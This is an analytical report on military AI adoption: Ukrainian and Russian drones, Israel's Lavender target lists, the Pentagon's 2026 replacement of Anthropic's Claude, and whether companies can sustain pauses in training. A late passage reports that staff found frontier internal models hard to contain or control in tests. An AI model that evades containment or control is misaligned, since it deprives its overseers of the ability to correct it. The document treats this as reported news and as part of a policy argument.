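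Ukrainian drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, according to the President of Ukraine, and more than 800,000 between the start of 2026 and June, according to Glavnoe's *Fedorov* (2026). These official totals are more credible than a general's estimate because Ukraine records each strike. But they leave out launches, so they don't show the hit rate, and they don't separate guided drones from ordinary ones.

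Ruzic doubts that a country at peace could copy the whole system, because Ukrainians tolerate its failures and personal risks only while their country's existence is at stake. He thinks other countries could borrow parts of it, such as stationing engineers with units and tying contracts to results in combat. If he is right, much of Ukraine's lead in drones over Western armies comes from being at war, and those armies would trail Ukraine whether or not they limited their use of AI.

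In Ukraine, a person picks every target. DroneXL reported that Ukraine deliberately keeps it that way for deep strikes because those drones spend hours over civilian areas. Some Ukrainian military experts fear that international rules on military AI would put Ukraine at a disadvantage. The Fourth Law disagrees and told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that such rules are "a competitive advantage, not a constraint", since they improve cooperation with partners.

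Russia accepts fewer limits on drone autonomy. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, but Russia has come closest with the V2U. There is little public evidence so far that the V2U has helped Russia more than drones whose pilots choose the targets. Most of the present benefit of autonomy seems to come from guidance over the last few hundred metres, which an army can use even if it requires a person to choose the target.

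### Russia's Lancet and Ruzic's comparison

Russia's best-known AI weapon is the Lancet, a loitering munition made by the company ZALA that costs $30,000–35,000. A reconnaissance drone finds a target, such as a howitzer or a radar, and passes on its position. The Lancet then flies there and dives at the target. Sanctions bar Russia from buying many of the parts, so ZALA has used smuggled ones, including Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer meant for robots.

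Ruzic's comparison of Western, Russian and Chinese ways of adopting military AI relies mainly on Russia's Lancet drone, which he uses to argue that shortages can make a military deadlier. Western armed forces try to remove risk before they field anything, while ZALA, the Lancet's maker, applies lessons from each use to the next production run, and its engineers respond within weeks to operators' complaints about range or jamming. He treats Ukraine separately, as a set of wartime improvisations rather than a lasting procurement system.

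Ruzic's evidence for the Lancet's success is a Russian claim that 77.7% of roughly 2,800 strikes had hit by mid-2024. LostArmour, the tracker he cites, compiles strikes from published footage, and soldiers have more reason to publish a hit than a miss. Suppose a unit launches 100 Lancets, 40 hit, and the army releases footage of 35 hits and 10 misses. The footage would show a hit rate of 78%, nearly twice the real one. Ruzic notes that military secrecy limits how well outsiders can verify failure rates. Even a correct figure would not show how much the AI contributed, because a human operator can steer a Lancet to its target.

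Ruzic also wants armed forces to judge weapons by their cost per target destroyed. He imagines a $30 million Reaper that destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 each, and a $30,000 munition that destroys one, for a tenth as much per target. But this assumes that every munition hits. At a 40% hit rate the munition's cost per target rises to $75,000, still a quarter of the Reaper's. The comparison also ignores the price of the Reaper's missiles and the surveillance it does between strikes. The measure is useful, and cheap munitions would probably still cost less per target against many targets, but by a smaller margin than his example suggests.

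Ruzic's claim that Russia adapts quickly is better supported than the hit rate, because analysts can see the changes in the weapons themselves. By early 2026 they had documented better antennas, stronger warheads and clearer video. But he also reports that the loss of Western components to sanctions disrupts production and lowers quality.

Neither side has kept a lead for long. CSIS's interviewees say engineers can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, which is why Ukrainian companies encrypt their guidance software. Russia has started sending jet-powered drones that are harder to catch, and Ukraine now shoots down 55% of them. According to Zoria (2026), *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, Volodymyr Zelenskyy says Russian documents show plans to spend about $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. That is more than two-thirds of what Singapore spent on its whole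 military in 2025. A state that sat out a year of this competition would miss many small corrections that soldiers and engineers make together, rather than any single decisive invention.

### Iran's drones and the small part AI played

Iran hurt American forces in 2026 with weapons that needed little or no AI. The ordinary Shahed drone uses satellite signals and its own motion sensors to fly to coordinates that its crew loads before launch. Scharre attributes the threat to the drone's price and numbers. On ChinaTalk, Horowitz asked listeners to imagine the Shaheds that Russia fires at Ukraine with guidance like that of Ukrainian FPV drones, which suggests he saw such guidance as still to come.

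The Iranian case is good evidence that a poorer state can resist a much richer one, but almost no evidence about who gains from AI. The United States had Maven and the world's best models, and they did not protect it from the Shahed, a drone that works without either. An American pause in frontier training would not have made the Shahed more dangerous.

AI could make the Shahed more dangerous, however. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates can hit a hangar but will miss a ship or a launcher that has moved. A module that recognizes the target could fix this, and even at $300 it would add less than 1% to the cost of a $35,000 Shahed. Adapting one to the drone would take work, because guidance gets harder as speed increases, as Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, has said of interceptors. But Russia already puts Jetson computers in its drones and exchanges military knowledge with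 Iran.

The defenders may have needed AI more than the attackers did. Bego (2026) reports in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that Ukrainian drone specialists went to help Gulf Arab states and American forces defend against Iran's drones. These rich governments could buy equipment on the market, but they still needed the experience of a much poorer country.

### Israel's target lists

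Israel is small and rich, and its armed forces have long experience of war. Bego notes that one index ranks its AI industry seventh in the world, though the country is 29th by economic output and 97th by population. Many of its technology workers have served in the armed forces, so soldiers and engineers know each other's work. If organizational capital matters as much as Horowitz thinks, Israel should absorb AI faster than most states, and it appears to have done so.

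Israel's armed forces use at least two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, to help find targets. The systems draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the armed forces used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting.

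Accounts differ on how Israeli officers used Lavender's lists. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published the testimony of six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war, that checks had found it wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military replied that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. Outsiders can't inspect the system or the approvals, so they can't tell which account is right.

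If the officers were right, about 3,700 of the people on the list did not belong there. Checking all 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty officers could do the longer check in a little over ten days of 12-hour shifts. In a war that lasted two years, requiring ten minutes per name would have slowed Israel very little.

The systems don't seem to have given Israel a decisive advantage either. Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023 despite Israeli surveillance of Gaza, and it survived two years of bombing by an air force that rarely lacked targets. As with the American campaign in Iran, finding targets faster did not achieve the aims of the war.

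### The middle powers and what they depend on

Britain, France, Germany, India, South Korea, Turkey and the Gulf states have far more money than Ukraine, but none of them leads in frontier AI. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) reports that the United States and China have most of the world's computing power and employ 70% of its top machine-learning researchers. Smaller states can license American models instead, because the main developers have dropped their bans on military use, as the Belfer Center notes.

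| State | What it backs at home | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | New defence-technology funds; an AI centre inside Ukraine's defence ministry | Palantir's software for its army; Ukrainian battle data |
| France | Mistral, a developer of general models | American chips |
| Germany | Helsing, a military AI company | American chips; experience from Ukraine |
| India | A state programme for defence start-ups | Foreign chips and frontier models |
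| South Korea | Large companies that work closely with the military | American chips, which in turn need Korean memory |
| Turkey | Its own armed drones, which it exports widely | Foreign chips and frontier models |
| Gulf states | Data centres, and open models from the United Arab Emirates | American chips, with Washington's permission; Ukrainian drone specialists |

These states worry about being cut off. Torsten Reil, a co-founder of Helsing, has said that Europe should build systems it controls so that it can also decide how much autonomy to accept. A government that relies on an American supplier is subject to Washington's choices about restraint as well as its own. If the United States limited what its companies could train, Britain's forces would get weaker tools without having had a say in the decision. France could keep using Mistral's models, though they would be some way behind.

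Some kinds of dependence on foreign suppliers don't last. When Canada stopped selling Turkey the cameras for its armed drones in 2020, a Turkish company produced a replacement, but nobody has done the same for advanced AI chips.

Bego expects the field to open up to smaller countries. EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier, and venture investment in European AI with military uses grew by around 80% in a year. She argues that if investors lost patience with the cost of frontier models, attention would shift to cheaper models and to applying them, where smaller countries can compete. But she doesn't assess how useful these systems are in battle or consider the possibility of artificial general intelligence. American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of NATO's European members combined.

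Together, the middle powers could afford to try to build frontier AI. Anthropic's compute costs about $40 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the European Union's defence spending. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace likes the idea of a joint effort but thinks it probably won't happen, according to Reed (2026). A joint effort would require governments with rival companies and different allies to agree on where to put the data centres and who could use the resulting AI in a war.

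*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) advises middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* gives Britain and Canada the same advice, arguing that models close to the best are good enough for most purposes, except military uses where milliseconds matter. South Korea is the most promising middle power for military adoption. It has stayed ready for war with North Korea for decades, its government steers large companies into arms production, and it exports weapons to three continents.

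### What open models change

The companies and armies that have absorbed AI fastest in these wars used small models. Ukrainian developers choose them because a large model wouldn't run on a cheap chip, and train them on small sets of images, often starting from free computer-vision software. A poor country could therefore copy the most effective military AI of the past three years without access to any frontier model.

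Open-weight general models add other abilities, above all in cyber operations and in sorting intelligence. The best ones trail the American frontier by four to ten months, so a middle power with good engineers can have almost everything the leaders had last year. But having these models doesn't give it the ability to train the next one. It depends on a few developers, most of them Chinese, to keep releasing their work, as Britain depends on American companies to keep selling.

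If the United States stopped training new models for two years while Chinese laboratories kept publishing theirs, South Korea or Turkey might then have better models than any American company had built. But the Pentagon could download the same models, unless it had ruled out Chinese models for fear of hidden flaws. The United States would fall behind a middle power only if that country connected the shared models to its forces faster, which it could already do without an American pause.

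Downloading a model does not help a military that has banned the use of AI in a given role. If the United States gave up self-steering drones, Russia and Ukraine would immediately be ahead of it in that role, and Turkey and others could pass it within a few years.

Armed groups can use the same cheap technology. The Belfer Center warns that open models could help terrorists and militias do more damage. The guidance hardware is not hard to find either. The Fourth Law's bomb-dropping module, for example, runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. A group that loses pilots faster than it can train them would gain as much from half an hour's training as an army does. It would still need people who can write or steal the software and keep it working as the enemy changes tactics, and most groups have few of them. An American pause in frontier training would take nothing away from these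 groups, because they don't use frontier models. If developers stopped publishing strong open models, future groups would have less to work with, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

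## Which firms can supply military AI, and what happens when one refuses

A company that sells a closed model can refuse a customer or limit how the customer uses it, but nobody can withdraw an open model once an army has downloaded it. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018, and in 2026 Anthropic insisted on limits that the Pentagon would not accept. Because competitors did not hold back in either case, these two cases come closest to testing the claim that another firm will step in when one refuses.

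### From a model to a military product

To sell frontier AI to an armed force, a firm has to pay to train a model or license one, get it onto classified networks, and have its own or a partner's engineers connect it to the customer's maps, sensors and files. The customer also needs funding that continues beyond a trial.

A firm can take longer to get onto secret networks than to train a model. Anthropic received its Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon accessed Claude Gov, the company's version for government, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

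Palantir did much of the work of connecting Claude to military systems. Its Maven system contained prompts and workflows built around Claude, and its Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, according to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). All the combatant commands use Maven, and Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg set out in a memo to make it a program of record, which would give it stable funding (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026)). By contrast, Replicator, the drone programme that fell far short of its target, never had its own budget.

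In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends on what the firm already knows and is largely a by-product of its own research. A firm that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may therefore be unable to judge or use what others discover later. Horowitz's organizational capital is about how readily an organization changes, while absorptive capacity depends on what its people already understand, so a very flexible software company may still not know what a radar operator needs.

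Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, applies the idea to frontier models. He argues that any company can now buy roughly the same model, so differences in results must come from the buyers. He lists six stages: choosing a model, integrating it, governing it, redesigning the work around it, getting people to use it, and seeing a result. If 60% of the projects reaching each stage passed it, fewer than 5% would pass all six (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). That would match a finding he cites, that about 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. But one can choose pass rates to match any total, and Costa works for HCLTech, which sells this kind of integration. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is better evidence, because Palantir kept the same customers and system and changed only the model.

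### Which firms have which part

| Kind of firm | What it has | What it needs from others | A contract or funding figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers (OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic) | Frontier models and the capital to train them | Cleared networks, integrators | Pentagon awards of up to $200 million each |
| Cloud and chip companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia) | Data centres, chips, some open models | Integrators | Undisclosed |
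| Integrators (Palantir) | Links to military data, trained users | Other firms' models | Maven-related contracts worth potentially more than $1 billion |
| Weapons start-ups (Anduril) | Their own drones, sensors and software | General models | A US Army agreement of March 2026 worth up to $20 billion over ten years |
| Traditional contractors (Lockheed Martin) | Factories, clearances, decades of orders | AI engineers and models | $24.3 billion for 296 F-35s, announced in 2025 |
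| European firms (Helsing, Mistral) | Governments that want a local supplier | American chips, larger orders | Helsing raised €600 million in 2025 |
| Chinese firms (iFlytek Digital, state arms companies) | A state that wants to buy | Advanced chips | About $256,000 for an average published PLA award |

The amounts aren't strictly comparable, because some are ceilings, one is investors' money, and the agreement with Anduril also covers hardware. But the firms that own weapons or links to military data have much larger deals than the firms that train the models. Costa cites a theory by the economist David Teece that would explain the difference. According to Teece, when rivals can imitate a core technology, the profits go to whoever controls the other things customers need to use it.

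A refusal by a model developer is easier to work around than a refusal by Palantir would be, because another developer can supply a similar model within weeks, while a new integrator would have to rebuild Maven's connections and retrain its users. Chinese companies have less freedom to refuse because, according to the Belfer Center, Chinese law compels them to cooperate with state security organs when asked.

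### Google leaves Project Maven

Google began work in 2017 on Project Maven's software for analysing drone video. Thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Google then published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

Palantir replaced Google shortly afterward and has remained Maven's main industry partner, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Press reports named Palantir as Google's successor by December 2019, so the change took at most about eighteen months after Google's announcement.

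Google's ban lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI. By the end of that year its Gemini model was running on GenAI.mil. OpenAI and Meta had also dropped their own bans by then.

By refusing, Google lost its place in a programme that has since become worth far more. The refusal also delayed the Pentagon, though nobody has published an estimate of how long. It may have influenced what other firms thought they could refuse, but any such effect had faded by 2026, when Anthropic was almost alone in its conflict with the Pentagon.

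### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's partners allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and on 9 January Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

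The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the emails in which Amodei gave his reasons. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could not see or block the department's prompts.

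Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected to giving a supplier any say in operations. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports in the court record, that operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael's concern about exceptions is serious, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to respond. But it applies more to exceptions granted by telephone than to a fixed prohibition, which a commander can plan around.

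On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If he refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies that depended on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic.

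The war with Iran began a day later, and American forces used Claude in it through Maven. Anthropic's refusal did not remove the model from the war, and the limits it had insisted on did not cover finding targets for human officers to approve.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the government under two laws and got opposite results. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Trump's order and Hegseth's measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The judge also found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under the procurement law Hegseth had cited, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. The evidence showed that the company could not reach, alter or shut down a model after delivery. She noted that the department had kept negotiating after declaring Anthropic a threat, and that the department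 was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the reasoning. The law covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so that it stops doing what the buyer needs, and the majority held that the motive doesn't matter. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shapes each new version of Claude in training, and the department would need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whichever firm replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

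On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

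The outcome will affect how much a firm risks by setting limits. If a refusal means only that the Pentagon buys elsewhere, a large developer can easily afford to refuse. Anthropic's award was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter, about 0.15% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The contractor ban was far more dangerous. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

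### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

| Date in 2026 | Days after Trump's order | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Claude is the only frontier model in use on classified networks |
| Mid-March | About 15 | OpenAI's services are available to agencies through Amazon's cloud |
| 1 May | 63 | The Pentagon clears eight firms for classified networks |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael says about 90% of the classified work has moved |
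| 11 October | 226 | Palantir's technology chief says the replacement is complete |

OpenAI became the Pentagon's first substitute for Anthropic when it signed an agreement at the end of February, almost as soon as Anthropic was out (heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*). Putting the substitute to use took longer. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, technicians can swap models on a classified network in minutes, but retraining the old model's users takes much longer. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven.

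*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said in September that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago". The department had ordered Claude removed within 180 days. It missed that early September deadline by some weeks, but seven months is still fast for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon's choice of models has grown less than the rise from one supplier to eight suggests. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, offer models that compete closely with Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter mainly for their data centres, and Nvidia and Reflection offer open models. Some of the eight had not finalised their contracts when the Pentagon announced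 the deals.

Having even three suppliers makes it less likely that refusals will leave the Pentagon without one. Suppose each developer had a 30% chance of refusing a particular use, independently of the others. The Pentagon would go without 30% of the time with one supplier, but only about 3% of the time with three (0.3³ = 0.027). In practice, refusals would not be independent. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so one company's stand might encourage another's. Henderson's warning suggests the opposite, since a firm that has watched the government punish a competitor for refusing is less likely to refuse too.

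### What the replacement cost

The Pentagon has not disclosed what it pays the eight firms or what it cost to rebuild Maven. The officials who say the change went smoothly have an interest in saying so. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael told reporters that Maven's users like newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and find xAI's Grok much faster.

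One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the government's setup, which did not allow users to build agents or connect the model to their email. The anecdote is therefore little evidence of how Claude compares with its replacements, though it suggests that connecting a model to users' tools matters more than the choice of model.

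Testing probably became harder with more suppliers. The cloud companies and the department test every new Claude model before it goes into use, since a new version replaces the old one entirely. If three developers each released four models a year, the department would have twelve to test instead of four, and Hegseth wants each in use within 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon did not add evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match the larger number of suppliers. They also say it missed its July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects, though they don't attribute the delay to the break with Anthropic.

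The Pentagon also gained, because the next developer that refuses will be easier to replace than Anthropic was, perhaps within weeks. Michael said relying on any single model had been a mistake, whoever made it, because that model might have fallen behind. Sankar says people who build applications in Palantir's software now choose among models. Smaller companies may also fill gaps. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals, regional commands and investors began calling defence AI start-ups after the ban.

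### Whether the limits survived

Anthropic kept its two prohibitions but lost the military customer they were meant to restrict. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause but said its agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The weapons restriction it published applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

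Under Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon would have needed the company's consent to change the limits. Under OpenAI's, the limit on weapons changes with Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon writes and which Trump has ordered it to update. OpenAI's contract therefore keeps Anthropic's limits mostly as a description of current policy. That may still be useful, because a lawyer or engineer at OpenAI can point to the contract if a military unit breaks the policy.

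Anthropic also kept some influence where it had a capability that others lacked. Its Mythos model is unusually good at cyber operations, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using it in spring 2026 despite Trump's ban. The terms are not public. A firm that sets limits on its model loses the sale if several competitors can match the model, but a firm several months ahead in a skill the government badly wants may be able to keep some of its conditions until competitors catch up.

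### Pausing when competitors do not

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* version 3.0 came out in the same week as the company's dispute with Hegseth, but it covers model development, not military use. In version 3.0, the company dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. According to TIME in February 2026, it says it will still delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

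Other developers had already made their safety promises depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, say publicly what it was doing, and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* says that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

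These clauses limit how long a pause can last. If a company is three months ahead and its competitors keep working, a pause that depends on being ahead ends after about three months at most, and a company in second place never has to start one. Each company also has to judge its position without seeing its competitors' unreleased models, so they can all sincerely believe that someone else is ahead. Rival governments face the same difficulty.

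Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

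OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Six days later Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. The weaker policy, Version 3.0, did not require a delay of that length, but it did not prevent one. However, a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and nobody outside can hold it to a date.

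Keeping a model internal is a much weaker form of restraint than not training it. The company can still use the model to write code and run experiments that help it build the next one, so its research may be speeding up while customers think it is falling behind. An armed force might also ask for private access to a model the public can't use, as Elbaum wants the Pentagon to do.

### Who could overtake a firm that paused

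If the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, a developer that stopped training new models would probably lose its lead to another American developer (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI) within about three months. Chinese developers would need roughly six to twelve months to catch up, by his figures. A follower such as Mistral would need much longer, because it lacks the compute to reach the frontier without a stronger model to learn from.

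If only one company paused, distillation would not slow much, because copiers could learn from the others' models. A joint American pause would remove that source too, so it could probably last longer than a single company's before anyone overtook the participants.

Unreleased models complicate these estimates. A company with an internal model six months ahead of its public one could stop training and still have something new to sell for a while. That wouldn't help if its staff are right that it can't release the model safely. Competitors may also be holding back models, so comparing public models can't show which company would be ahead.

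The Pentagon might not notice if a developer paused briefly. Claude's replacements took seven months to become established under a presidential order, and a model slightly worse than the newest one can still do most of the same tasks. But now that several models run side by side in Maven, users can switch between them without an order. A developer that fell clearly behind could lose most of its military users in a few weeks, and they could return almost as quickly if it caught up.

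A pause does lasting damage if the company loses the people who give it absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use others' discoveries. Anthropic's delay covers the first stage of training its next model, and its researchers can still run experiments, study published work and improve safeguards. On Cohen and Levinthal's account, they would remain able to use what others discovered. If a longer pause sent those researchers to OpenAI or Google, Anthropic would resume training with the same chips but much less knowledge of how to use them.
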